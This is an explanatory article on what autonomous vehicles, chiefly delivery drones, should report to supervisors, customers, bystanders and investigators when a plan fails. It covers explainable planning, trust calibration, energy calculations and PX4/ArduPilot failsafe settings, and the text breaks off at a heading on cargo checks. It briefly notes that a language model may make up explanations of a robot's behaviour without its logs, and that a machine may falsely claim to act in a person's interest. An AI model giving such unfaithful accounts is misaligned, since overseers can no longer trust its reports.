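# What an autonomous vehicle should report when its plan fails

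## What can go wrong with an autonomous vehicle's plan, and who needs to know what?

An autonomous vehicle is a drone, car, boat or submarine that makes at least some of its own decisions about where to go and how, under human supervision that ranges from constant to almost none. Its mission is a goal with constraints, such as delivering a parcel by noon. Planning software works out a sequence of actions that should reach the goal if its assumptions hold. Often they don't, because a headwind drains the battery, a road closes, a sensor fails or the wrong crate is on board. The vehicle then departs from its plan, and someone needs to know. That may be the person in charge, the person waiting for the parcel, or perhaps the owner of the property where the vehicle landed. Researchers in robotics, AI planning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to work out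 what each of these people should be told.

### Four reasons for a drone to turn round

A pharmacy sends a drone across town with a parcel that must arrive by noon. Halfway there, over a river, the drone slows and turns back. The customer, tracking it on a phone, sees a dot reverse direction. A supervisor monitoring thirty other drones sees much the same thing. At least four explanations fit what they see.

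A vehicle's plan can fail because a part has failed. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes two such faults in a package-delivery drone. The drone's software has five plans for making a delivery. Three are alternative flight paths, each with a success condition (the drone registers that it is at the destination) and a failure condition. When the failure condition is met, one of two preset recovery plans, known as failsafes, takes over. The drone returns to base after a sensor malfunction, but after an engine malfunction it lands, parks itself and sends its GPS coordinates to a human teammate, who has to retrieve it.

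A plan can also change when nothing has broken. For example, a crane may block the direct route, but the planning software finds a way round that starts further back, and the parcel will still arrive at ten to twelve. This is a deviation, a departure from the expected plan in which the vehicle may still reach the goal. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) built such deviations into simulations and then into a trial with two crewless boats on the Charles River in Boston, where obstacles appeared during a survey and forced a change of course.

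The drone may also have had two conflicting goals. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes rescue drones that normally raise an alert when the battery runs low and then fly back to the launch point. Discussions with the US Navy about sailors overboard led to an exception. If a drone has found a victim and no other drone or rescue crew is near, the system turns off the automatic return, and when the battery dies the drone lands on the water and serves as a beacon. Saving the drone and saving the person are both legitimate goals, and the designers decided in advance which takes priority. A person on the scene may disagree and override the vehicle, that is, replace its decision with a command. In the pharmacy's case, the competing goal might be to deliver a defibrillator that somebody needs more urgently than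 the customer needs the parcel. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes a military example, in which a robot drops a high-priority goal to pursue another and its commander wants to know why.

In the last story the drone aborts, meaning it abandons its goal or what remains of it. *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) describes two low-battery cases in simulated flights. The drone aborts its mission and returns to its charging pad when the charge is low, but lands on the spot if the charge is critically low, because the trip home has become too dangerous. In another of those flights, the drone gets home without trouble but then flies a widening spiral because its camera cannot find the markers on the pad. A neighbour watching would probably find the spiral the most alarming of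 the three behaviours.

The categories overlap. A single flight can involve both a fault and an abort, because a fault is a cause and an abort is an outcome. They are still useful to separate because they require different responses. A fault requires a mechanic, and perhaps grounding other drones of the same type. A justified change of route requires no response. When the software has chosen between goals, someone with authority should check the choice. After an abort, someone has to send another drone or call the customer.

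If an operator mistakes a harmless deviation for a failure, a delivery can be lost even though the vehicle behaved correctly. *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) gives the example of robots that leave their flight plans to search for survivors after a disaster. If the people in charge cannot see the purpose of the change, they may well override it. Gavriilidis and colleagues similarly note that valid but confusing behaviour by a marine vehicle can lead an operator to abort the mission.

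### Status reports and explanations

The simplest message a vehicle can send is a status report, which says what condition it is in and what it is doing, without giving reasons, such as "Returning to base, battery 41%, height 60 metres". An explanation says why the vehicle did something, or why it could not, such as "returning to base because the left motor is overheating". Agrawal and colleagues make this distinction for rescue drones, and want an explanation to include the information the drone had when it made the decision, the decision itself, and a rationale that a human can follow. Including the information the drone had can show that it made a sound decision from bad data. If a drone turned back because of a false wind reading, for example, it needs a new wind sensor.

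A status report that gives no reason leaves readers to guess one. Someone who reads "Returning to base, battery 41%" is likely to conclude that the battery is to blame. An explanation can also be true but useless. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, warn against answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of nearly every action in any plan. They say that a person who asks why wants a particular piece of knowledge that the system must have and the person lacks.

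It helps to distinguish the context in an explanation from the history. Context is the circumstances that caused the failure (gusts over the river that exceeded the drone's limit), and history is the actions that came before it (two attempts to cross, both broken off). An explanation can lack either one. It must also be faithful, giving the causes that actually produced the behaviour and not merely a plausible story. This has become a practical worry now that language models can phrase an answer to almost any question. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up the answer. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines transparency as the transfer of information that is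 honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and presented in a form meaningful to the person who receives it.

### The questions a report can answer

Someone who learns that the drone has turned around may want to know what happened, what caused it, why the drone didn't do what they expected, what happens next, how certain the vehicle's assessment is, and what they need to do. A good report rarely answers all six of these questions.

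The simplest thing to report is what happened, but even that can be described in more or less detail. Langley and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent should be able to report its actions at different levels of abstraction, explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted, and, on request, propose what would have been better in hindsight.

Why-questions usually carry a hidden comparison. "Why did you turn round?" tends to mean "why did you turn round instead of carrying on?", and the alternative the person had in mind is the foil. A contrastive explanation answers that question and limits itself to the reasons that separate the two courses. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) states what such an answer has to achieve. Write $\pi$ for the plan the vehicle followed and $\pi'$ for the foil. The explanation must let the person verify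 one of two things:

- the planner, given this problem, could not have arrived at $\pi'$; or
- it could have, but $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ by some criterion, such as cost or preference.

For the pharmacy's drone, the two answers might be "with this headwind the battery would not have lasted to your address" and "I could have reached you, but only by flying over a school at playtime". A foil can be partial, as in "Why didn't you follow the railway?" An answer to that question has to address every plan that follows the railway.

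People and planners may use different measures to compare plans. Fox and colleagues note that one plan can take longer but cost less than another, so either could count as better. If the customer cares about minutes and the planner was minimizing energy use, the explanation should point out the difference. They also single out the question "why can't you do that?" This is easy to answer when the action is currently impossible, for example when a jammed hatch prevents the drone from releasing the parcel. It is harder when the action is possible but would make the goal unreachable later, because the system has to establish that no plan would work from that point and then summarize an exhaustive search in a form a person can read.

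Two more of their questions concern changes during a mission: why does the vehicle need a new plan now, and why doesn't it? The system answers "why replan?" by naming the assumption in the old plan that turned out to be false. An observer asks "why not replan?" after noticing something odd. For example, an unexpected current may slow an underwater vehicle so that every leg takes longer than forecast, but the plan still works because it had slack. In that case, the observer needs to know about the slack. If nothing has diverged from the plan and the observer misunderstood it from the start, the observer needs to see the plan.

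The remaining questions concern what happens next. Lyons and Havig say that a robot that has departed from its plan should communicate the consequences as well as the reason, especially when a human must help form a new course of action. If the robot also reports how certain it is, that person can judge how much to check. The robot can also request a specific action. In Agrawal and colleagues' river-rescue system, for example, a drone that may have spotted someone in the water streams the picture to the commander and asks for confirmation.

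All six questions that Fox and colleagues list are why-questions, and researchers on explainable robots have mostly studied why-questions too. The public appears to be curious about other things. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people recruited online short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would ask the robot. Of these, 21.4% were about the details of what the robot had done and 9.8% were why-questions, even though the instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle possible problems as the most important, and why-questions as the second least important. People new to robots asked for simple facts more often than experienced people did.

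Those figures come from household robots that were mostly succeeding. Only a few of the written scenarios contained a failure, such as a broken plate, and 26 of the questions asked why the robot had failed or could not do something. A customer who sees their medicine flying away may well ask why sooner. Still, the result is evidence against a report that gives reasons without the facts.

### Who receives a report, and what they can do with it

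Winfield and colleagues divide the people to whom a system should be transparent into users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Certifiers and lawyers work mainly from test evidence, company records and other people's findings, and seldom deal with individual failed deliveries. "Users" is too broad a category for vehicles because it includes people with very different powers.

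A fleet supervisor watches many vehicles and intervenes occasionally. Agrawal and colleagues give such a person three options: adding information, changing what a drone has permission to do, and issuing a direct command. Adding information is the least intrusive and is often enough. In their firefighting scenario, the crew enter that they have seen smoke at one end of a building, and the drones revise their own survey plan. Supervisors have little attention to spare, and Lyons and Havig warn that monitoring several robots at once can lead people to make decisions poorly. A report to a supervisor therefore has to make immediately clear whether it calls for action.

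A remote assistant helps one vehicle at a time, when that vehicle sends a request for help. For example, a driverless car may send one when it cannot determine whether a police officer is waving it on. The assistant can answer if the report contains the question and the relevant picture. A list of everything the car's sensors have registered would only slow the assistant down.

Passengers need different information depending on the type of car. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) distinguishes cars that may hand control back to a driver, who needs information to take over safely, from cars that handle every situation themselves, where explanations mostly serve comfort and trust. The review also cites a study in which people agreed that they wanted explanations for near-crashes and emergencies but cared less about explanations for ordinary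 driving.

The customer or cargo owner has no control over the vehicle, but they can wait, order again, or collect the parcel. They may also know something that nobody else does, such as that the medicine inside spoils after an hour out of the fridge. An early report gives them the chance to pass that on.

Bystanders never agreed to deal with the vehicle. For them, the draft standard first requires an autonomous system to identify itself as one, then covers warnings and information about the data it records. Someone who finds a drone on the lawn needs to know whether it is safe to approach and whom to call.

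Investigators come last and need the most. The scale that Winfield and colleagues describe for them runs from 0 to 5, each level including those below:

1. a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident;
2. a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs;
3. the same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added;
4. the reasons for those decisions;
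5. tools that help the investigator visualise the log.

The third and fourth levels differ as a status report differs from an explanation, but here the record has to last until somebody reads it months later. End users have a separate scale, which goes from a manual through an interactive simulation to a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and then one that answers "what would you do if…?" In 2021 the group judged both functions to be ahead of the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made the conversation easy, but making the answers true is still hard.

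Bandwidth and privacy limit what each recipient can be told, and when. Underwater vehicles have little bandwidth for updates, as Gavriilidis and colleagues note, so a supervisor on shore may get a few words during the dive and the full account after recovery. The draft standard acknowledges that reporting can conflict with privacy. For example, the neighbour with the drone on the lawn should not be told what the pharmacy packed. The table lists the drone's four stories and the people who might hear about them. Where the recipient is a passenger, it assumes a passenger vehicle instead of the drone.

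| Event | Fleet supervisor or remote assistant | Passenger, customer or cargo owner | Bystander | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | What failed, how sure is the diagnosis, does the vehicle need a repair or recovery crew? | What happens next, and am I safe or is my parcel? | Should I keep away? | What did the sensors record, and what set off the failsafe? |
| Justified change of plan | Why not the old route, and can I leave it alone? | What is the new arrival time? | Usually nothing | Why did the route change, if harm followed? |
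| Choice between goals | Why did this goal come first, and should I override? | Why did my trip or parcel lose out, and when will it come? | Usually nothing | What ranking of goals was in force, and who set it? |
| Abort | Why, where are the vehicle and its load, and what does it need from me? | How do I get there, or get my parcel, now? | What is this thing, is it safe, whom do I call? | What was the full sequence of events and reasons? |

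### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

A report works by changing its reader's mental model, which is the reader's set of beliefs about what the vehicle can do, what it is doing and why. People use mental models to predict what will happen. When a delivery drone turns back, a customer who believes that drones do so only when they break will wrongly predict that the parcel is not coming today.

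Situation awareness is the part of this knowledge that concerns the present. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen soon. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) takes these levels as its starting point. The supervisor perceives that the dot has reversed, comprehends that the drone is avoiding a crane, and projects that it will arrive at ten to twelve. Each level builds on the one before, and a bare status report helps the supervisor only with the first.

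Trust is different from understanding, since someone can understand a vehicle perfectly and distrust it as a result. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on vehicles still cites, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour that also depends on other factors. For example, an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on.

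Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust and leads to disuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing much of their benefit. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A supervisor with highly specific trust who learns that the drone misjudged its battery in freezing air will doubt its battery estimates in freezing air but still trust its navigation. To do this, the supervisor needs a report of the cause, not just a status report of "mission failed".

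A good report sometimes ought to lower trust. Chen and colleagues say that if more information shows a system to be unreliable, people should trust it less. They sort the possible results with a scheme from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate correct detections from misses and false alarms. Suppose the drone has decided to return. If the decision is right, accepting it is a hit and overriding it is a miss. If the decision is wrong, accepting it is a false alarm and replacing it with a better one is a correct rejection. The fifth outcome, in which the drone and the supervisor's correction are both wrong, is called an error. A rating of how much people trust a vehicle doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, which is a reason for caution about any study that measures only trust.

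People also have different grounds for trust. In 1995, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the skill to do the task, integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence is having aims in line with that person's own. Lee and See adapt these to automation as performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

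The drone's four stories affect these grounds differently. A failed sensor casts doubt on the drone's ability. A choice between goals need not, since the drone may have carried out the switch flawlessly. The customer's complaint is then that the drone was serving somebody else, and a report that its motors are in excellent condition would not address that. Lyons and Havig suggest that robots could signal benevolence in words, for instance by presenting a recommended change as being in the person's best interests. This is risky because a machine can say this whether or not it is true, and it is false when a delivery company has ranked another customer higher.

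### Three levels of transparency

Researchers on military robots have most often used the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model to decide what to display. The model, which Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts the information a system can display about itself into three levels.

Level 1 is the current state and plan, including the vehicle's location, goal and intended actions. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 is the projected outcome, including the predicted consequences, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in both. For the drone over the river, level 1 might read "returning to base", level 2 "wind over the river exceeds the limit for this load", and level 3 "arrival at base in six minutes, 95% likely; new delivery attempt possible at two o'clock if the wind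 drops".

The levels resemble Endsley's, but in his theory comprehension builds on perception and projection builds on comprehension, while a designer using the SAT model may leave a level out. For example, Chen and colleagues describe an operator short of time who may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Extra levels also give the operator more to read.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an update of the model, applies it to a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The mule's software weighs competing motives, such as finishing the current mission and keeping enough resources for the next one. Level 1 of its display shows the mule's location, resources and goal. Level 2 shows the motive that currently weighs most, such as time. Level 3 shows forecast resource use and arrival time,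 with halos around the icons of uncertain items. Without this information, a mule that stopped short of the rally point to save its battery would look the same as one that had broken down.

The update also shows why level 2 can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Suppose an agent's plan respects three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the agent displays its reasoning, the operator can remove that constraint and get a better plan, whereas neither will discover the mistake if the agent displays only the plan. The same applies to a delivery supervisor who knows that the police have just lifted a flight ban over the bridge.

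The model has gaps as a guide to reporting failed plans. It describes a live display, so it mostly leaves out the sequence of past events that an investigator wants. None of its three levels covers a request for help, either. The 2018 update moves towards this by adding two-way communication, so that people can correct the agent as well as read its display.

### Deciding in advance when a drone must explain itself

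The SAT model offers a menu, and leaves open which events deserve an explanation at all. Agrawal and colleagues approach that as a matter of requirements engineering, the part of software design that settles what a system must do before anyone builds it. They wrote 17 questions for designers to put to the people who will work with a group of drones. Four of them deal with explanations:

- In what concrete situations would people require the drone to explain itself?
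- Why does it need to explain itself at that point, for instance because its behaviour is unexpected?
- What information must the explanation include, such as the current task, goals, actions and rationale?
- When might a person override the decision on the strength of the explanation, and what form would the override take: a command, some feedback, or a lower level of autonomy?

The last question is the most useful of the four because it connects what a report says to what its reader can do. If no answer to "why?" would change what the supervisor does next, a status report is enough. Explanations also depend on what the software outputs. In the group's model of the system, each component that makes an autonomous decision outputs a rationale at that moment, for use in a later explanation.

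The questions grew out of five emergency and scientific uses, including river rescue with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, and defibrillator delivery. The group then tried them on a sixth use, a burning building, by reviewing notes from 2019 brainstorming sessions, and acknowledged that the questions still needed testing in live interviews. Its two worked examples, replacing a drone with a low battery and surveying the building, work through the questions on autonomy and human intervention but don't answer the four on explanation.

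The pharmacy's drone might need to send an explanation whenever it turns back with the parcel still on board, because the supervisor expects it to go on and cannot tell from the map whether it has a fault or is taking a detour. The explanation would need to include the cause, the state of the battery and the parcel, and the new arrival time if there is one. If the cause is a flight ban, the supervisor may know that the ban has ended and can then order the drone to continue. If the motor is overheating, ordering the drone to continue would not make sense, so the report should leave out that option and include a request for someone to meet the drone when it lands.

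## What should a vehicle report when its battery is too low to finish?

To judge whether a vehicle can finish its mission, a supervisor needs to know how much energy it will take to reach the goal, how much it will take to get home from there, how far off each estimate could be, and what reserve the operator wants left at landing. Ground-station screens already show a drone's battery level as a percentage, but that isn't enough to judge by. A level of 50% may be ample for a drone one kilometre from base and far too little for one with ten kilometres still to fly into a strong wind.

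### The energy calculation

Suppose a drone leaves base with 600 watt-hours (Wh) in its battery to deliver a parcel 12 km away by noon. The operator wants a reserve of at least 120 Wh at landing. The plan assumes 18 Wh/km in each direction, so the round trip takes 432 Wh and the drone should land with 168 Wh, 48 Wh above the reserve. But a headwind raises outbound use to 28 Wh/km, so after 4 km the battery holds 488 Wh.

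Write $E$ for the energy left, $x$ for the distance from base, $L$ for the customer's distance from base, and $c_{out}$ and $c_{home}$ for the energy used per kilometre in each direction. The drone will land with:

- $E - c_{out}(L - x) - c_{home}L = 488 - 224 - 216 = 48$ Wh if it delivers the parcel and then flies home;
- $E - c_{home}x = 488 - 72 = 416$ Wh if it turns back now.

It doesn't have to turn back yet. If it started with $E_0$ and must land with the reserve $R$, the furthest point from which it can return is

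$$d = \frac{E_0 - R}{c_{out} + c_{home}} = \frac{480}{46} \approx 10.4 \text{ km}.$$

The drone runs out of spare energy much earlier than that, after 4.8 km, because the plan had 48 Wh to spare and the headwind adds 10 Wh/km to consumption. From then on, it would land with less than its planned reserve even if the wind stopped immediately and the rest of the flight went to plan. Between 4.8 km and 10.4 km the gauge falls from 78% to 51%, and those readings don't look alarming.

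The forecast of battery charge at landing is more certain if the drone turns back, because it then has 4 km left to fly, compared with 20 km if it delivers first. If the drone uses 3 Wh/km more than expected, it would need an extra 12 Wh to turn back or an extra 60 Wh to deliver first. If it delivered first, it would run out of charge before reaching home.

The second forecast may also be too pessimistic, because a headwind on the way out should be a tailwind on the way back. Say the drone cruises at 56 km/h in still air and the wind slows it to 36 km/h over the ground. It uses 18 Wh/km in still air and 28 Wh/km into the wind, so it draws about 1,000 watts in both cases. With the wind behind it, the drone would fly at 76 km/h, use about 13 Wh/km and land with about 105 Wh. That is still below the reserve, so the conclusion holds. The report should mention the tailwind anyway, because a supervisor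 who thinks of it may otherwise suspect that the planning software ignored it.

The charge reading can be wrong too. *Critical Battery*, a support page from the drone maker Sentera, warns that a poorly seated battery can report 1% charge and trigger the failsafe. A report can help by including how the reading changed. A sudden drop from 80% to 1% suggests a bad connection, while a steady decline at one and a half times the planned rate suggests wind, extra weight or an ageing battery.

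### A poor report and a good one

A poor report of the drone's situation at 4 km might read:

> Drone 14: low battery (81%). Returning to base.

A supervisor would probably conclude that the drone has a faulty sensor, because 81% isn't low, and might well override a sound decision. Even a supervisor who believes the message cannot tell what the alternatives are or how long they will remain available.

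If it is now 11:37, a better report would be:

> Drone 14 cannot deliver and get home with its reserve intact, because a headwind has raised energy use from the planned 18 Wh/km to 28. It will land with 416 Wh if it turns back now, or with about 48 Wh, possibly none, if it delivers first. The reserve is 120 Wh. It will turn back at 11:39 unless you choose otherwise, and you can postpone this until 11:47 at the latest. It could instead deliver at 11:50 and then land at the Mill Lane depot with 174 Wh. Can you confirm that the pad there is free?

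The 11:47 limit is based on the last point where the drone can turn back. That point is 6.4 km ahead, which takes almost eleven minutes at 36 km/h. Rounding down to ten minutes has the drone turn back 10 km out and land with 140 Wh, 20 Wh above the reserve. The alternative works because the depot in this example is 5 km from the customer, so the drone does not need enough energy to fly all the way home.

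Most current drones could not generate that last option. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, find that drones typically rely on preset responses to foreseeable problems such as low energy, and that these responses are not based on the mission's goals. In one plan for delivering parts to an offshore wind farm, for example, the drone can only return home when something goes wrong or, as a last resort, crash into the sea on purpose.

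Nagarajan and colleagues want drones to do more of this reasoning on board, partly because the person on the ground may have an unreliable link, outdated information or too many other vehicles to watch. Those are also reasons to state in the report what the vehicle will do if nobody answers, so that the supervisor can safely ignore the message.

### What current flight software does

Many drone makers build on PX4 or ArduPilot, two open-source autopilot programs. Both can communicate with ground stations through MAVLink, a standard format for drone messages.

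PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes three battery levels, which the operator sets as percentages: warn (the parameter BAT_LOW_THR), failsafe or critical (BAT_CRIT_THR) and emergency (BAT_EMERGEN_THR). A thread on the PX4 forum, *Hello Guys*, gives the defaults as 15%, 7% and 5%. The parameter COM_LOW_BAT_ACT determines the response. With option 0, the software only sends warnings. With option 3, which the documentation recommends, the drone returns at the critical level and lands on the spot at the emergency level.

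ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes a different trigger for its multicopters. The failsafe acts when the voltage stays below BATT_LOW_VOLT (10.5 volts by default) for more than ten seconds, or when the remaining capacity falls below BATT_LOW_MAH, which the documentation suggests setting to 20% of a full battery. A buzzer sounds, yellow lights flash and the ground station displays "Low Battery!" The drone then carries out the action set in BATT_FS_LOW_ACT. The documentation recommends returning to the launch point, or landing if the drone has no good estimate of its position. Operators can set a second, lower threshold with its own action.

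Companies that fly these systems choose their own battery levels for each response. For example, an archived manual page from the drone-delivery company DroneUp, *05 ab ap low energy failsafe*, sets the return at 30% and an immediate landing at 11%.

The table applies these thresholds to the example, assuming that the drone carries on, delivers the parcel and flies home at 18 Wh/km.

| Position | Energy left | What happens |
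|---|---|---|
| 4.8 km out | 466 Wh (78%) | The plan's spare energy runs out; no threshold reacts |
| 10.4 km out | 308 Wh (51%) | Last chance to return with the full reserve; no threshold reacts |
| At the customer | 264 Wh (44%) | The drone delivers the parcel |
| 7.3 km from home | 180 Wh (30%) | DroneUp's level for a return, but the drone is already returning |
| 4 km from home | 120 Wh (20%) | ArduPilot's suggested capacity threshold; the drone starts to use its reserve |
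| 2.3 km from home | 90 Wh (15%) | PX4's default warning |
| 1 km from home | 66 Wh (11%) | DroneUp's level for landing on the spot |
| Base | 48 Wh (8%) | The drone lands, just above PX4's default critical level |

None of the percentage thresholds triggers while the drone can still return to base with its reserve intact. One of them would make it land in a stranger's garden a kilometre from base. Raising the thresholds would not fix this, because a threshold high enough to turn this drone back in time (51%) would also turn back drones on short trips that were in no danger.

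PX4 has a better check, called the distance-aware return. It compares the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, including the climb, descent and landing. Operators can multiply the time home by a safety factor (RTL_TIME_FACTOR) and add a fixed margin (RTL_TIME_MARGIN). Under option 3, the drone turns back when the remaining time falls to that total. Under options without this check, PX4 only sends the warning "Low remaining flight time, return advised".

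At 1,000 watts, the example's 120 Wh reserve lasts about seven minutes. If the operator enters seven minutes as the margin, PX4 will correctly turn the drone around about 10.4 km out. But the check covers only the trip home, not the delivery, so the drone would fly 5.6 km past the point where its spare energy ran out before anyone learned of the problem. To catch it earlier, the software would have to recalculate the whole mission as the wind changes.

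The check can also be off without anyone noticing. PX4 needs an estimate of the remaining flight time, and for many batteries it can calculate one only if somebody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Without the estimate, PX4 never triggers the distance-aware return and sends no warning. A drone with plenty of energy also sends no warning, so a supervisor cannot tell the two cases apart. A drone should therefore report before take-off whether the check is running.

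Two drones with the same setting may also behave differently if one has older software. According to the release notes for PX4 v1.18, the current stable version, v1.17 had the distance-aware return off by default. Version 1.18 made it part of option 3 again and added an option 5 for operators who don't want it.

The messages mostly give a level and some advice. In an ArduPilot forum thread, *Battery Failsafe HUD Message*, a user quotes one from a flight log that gives the battery's number, voltage (10.47) and charge used, but no cause or next step. DroneUp's manual page *05 ap low energy failsafe* lists five possible causes of a low-energy alert: a long flight, a worn battery, cold weather, a heavy load and inefficient flying conditions. The pilot has to work out which one applies. The drone in the example could narrow down the causes by comparing its ground speed with its airspeed.

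The status "returning" is also becoming less informative. The development version of PX4 has a setting that sends a drone home if its battery will last the trip, and otherwise to the nearest rally point, a safe landing place the operator chose in advance. A crew waiting at base needs to know which of the two the drone is flying to.

ArduPilot's *rover failsafes* lists no action as the default for ground vehicles, but operators can set the vehicle to return, stop or shut down its motors. A stopped delivery robot can usually wait for help, so its report needs a location more than a deadline.

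### How long a person has to intervene

For most failsafes, PX4 first puts the vehicle into a hold to give the user time to notice and override the action. A multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles for the number of seconds set in COM_FAIL_ACT_T, which operators can increase or set to zero. Moving the control sticks has no effect during the hold, so the pilot has to switch to another flight mode to take over. Once the drone is on its way home, PX4 does not cancel the return if the battery estimate improves, for example because the wind drops. Somebody has to send the drone back out, so it should report the improved estimate in a second message.

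ArduPilot's documentation describes no such hold. The ten seconds of low voltage come before the alarm and serve to confirm the reading, so they give the pilot no time to react. The pilot can take control after the return has begun by switching modes, but the battery failsafe will not trigger again on that flight unless the operator has set up the second threshold. The report should warn anyone about to override the return that they may be removing the drone's last automatic protection.

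A technician who knows, for example, that the battery has a loose connection can stop a mistaken return in a few seconds, but phoning a depot to ask whether a landing pad is free takes longer. In the example, the supervisor can have up to ten minutes to call because the software reports the problem while the drone still has energy to spare. More time helps only if people use it to make good decisions, and experiments on overriding are needed to test whether they do.

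PX4 already calculates most of what it would need to state such a deadline. Its *RtlTimeEstimate (UORB message)* documents an internal message that gives the estimated time to get home, both with and without a safety allowance. The slack is the remaining flight time minus the estimate that includes the allowance. At 4 km, the example drone has 29 minutes of flight left and needs about 4.3 minutes to get home, so with the seven-minute margin its slack is about 17.6 minutes.

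The drone could spend that time hovering, if hovering takes the same power as cruising. If it keeps flying outward, the slack disappears faster, because every minute uses a minute of battery and also lengthens the trip home. With speeds $v_{out}$ and $v_{home}$ over the ground, a safety factor of one and slack $S$, the time left to decide is

$$t = \frac{S}{1 + v_{out}/v_{home}} = \frac{17.6}{1 + 36/56} \approx 10.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

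This matches the energy calculation. It also shows why a ground station should not display only the remaining flight time, which MAVLink's BATTERY_STATUS message can carry in its time_remaining field. A supervisor who sees 29 minutes may think they have 29 minutes to decide.

### When the link is poor

A vehicle with little bandwidth, such as a submarine or a drone on a satellite link, cannot send four paragraphs. It can send codes for the event, the cause and the planned action, together with its identity, the time it will act and the predicted energy at landing. Six bytes would be enough if both sides had agreed on the codes beforehand:

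> 14 / CANNOT FINISH / HEADWIND / RETURN / 11:39 / 69%

Here 69% is the charge the drone would have on landing if it turned back immediately. Software on shore can expand the codes into a sentence and add the planned figures, which it already has. The message should give a clock time, because "in two minutes" is wrong if the message arrives a minute late. If a reply could not reach the vehicle before it has to act, the report should state what the vehicle has decided instead of offering a choice.

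Existing formats partly support this. In a PX4 forum thread, *What is the mavlink message that contains the failsafe information*, a user reports finding only one MAVLink message with a failsafe field, HIGH_LATENCY. When the user triggered a low-battery failsafe in simulation, the expected message did not appear. This is one person's test, but it is a good reason to trigger the failsafe on purpose before relying on the message in the field.

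### When another vehicle must take the parcel

A dispatcher who has to reassign the parcel needs its identity, weight, destination and deadline, and where and when another vehicle can pick it up, but not how many watt-hours the drone has left. If the drone turns back at 11:39, the parcel will be at base by about 11:45. Postponing the turn by eight minutes, to 11:47, would delay the parcel by thirteen minutes, to about 11:58, which is too late for anyone else to deliver it by noon. The good report therefore has an early default and lets the supervisor ask for more time, instead of using all ten minutes automatically.

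The dispatcher also needs to know the cause. If the battery is worn, a fresh one solves the problem. If the cause is a headwind, the same drone with a full battery would again land with about 48 Wh, as would any other drone of that type, so the parcel has to go by road or in an aircraft with a longer range.

*TriDeliver* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for drones, human couriers and cars to share out deliveries that would suit this situation. A control centre broadcasts the details of a parcel. Each vehicle or courier works out whether it could take the job and replies with a short offer giving the estimated delivery time, the extra cost and the spare energy or other capacity it would have. The centre picks an offer, and the chosen vehicle confirms that the offer still holds. Vehicles send offers only when something important happens, which keeps message traffic low. In a simulation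 based on a month of delivery orders and taxi trips in Shanghai, the system delivered 97.6% of orders. However, the orders and taxi trips came from different periods, and the figure measures the whole dispatch system, so it doesn't show how well the short offers would work after a failed flight.

### When the customer only needs a time

The customer's report can be shorter still:

> Strong wind has delayed your parcel. It should now arrive at about 12:25.

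The company should wait to message the customer until another vehicle has confirmed the job, since the first estimate might need correcting a few minutes later. At 11:37 nobody knows whether the parcel will be late. If the supervisor approves the landing at Mill Lane, the drone delivers at 11:50 and the customer doesn't need a message.

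## What should it report when the cargo is damaged or is not the right cargo?

A drone carrying the wrong parcel may be working perfectly. It could deliver the parcel on time and record a successful mission even though the customer received somebody else's medicine.

The evidence for a cargo problem is usually weaker than for a battery problem. A drone measures its battery throughout the flight and can compare the readings with its forecast, but most of what matters about a parcel is inside a closed box. The mistake may also be the pharmacy's, a supplier's or the customer's. If the report makes it look like a vehicle fault, a mechanic will inspect a drone that has nothing wrong with it.

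The fleet supervisor may not have the right to decide whether to deliver the load, hold it or return it. A supervisor can judge whether the battery allows a return trip, but the cargo's owner, or someone acting for the owner, has to decide whether a dented box matters. The supervisor therefore needs a report that the drone is waiting and until when, while the pharmacist needs a separate report with the evidence and a question to answer. Cargo that leaks or smokes is an exception, because the operator has to make the area safe before asking anyone's permission.

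### What each check can establish

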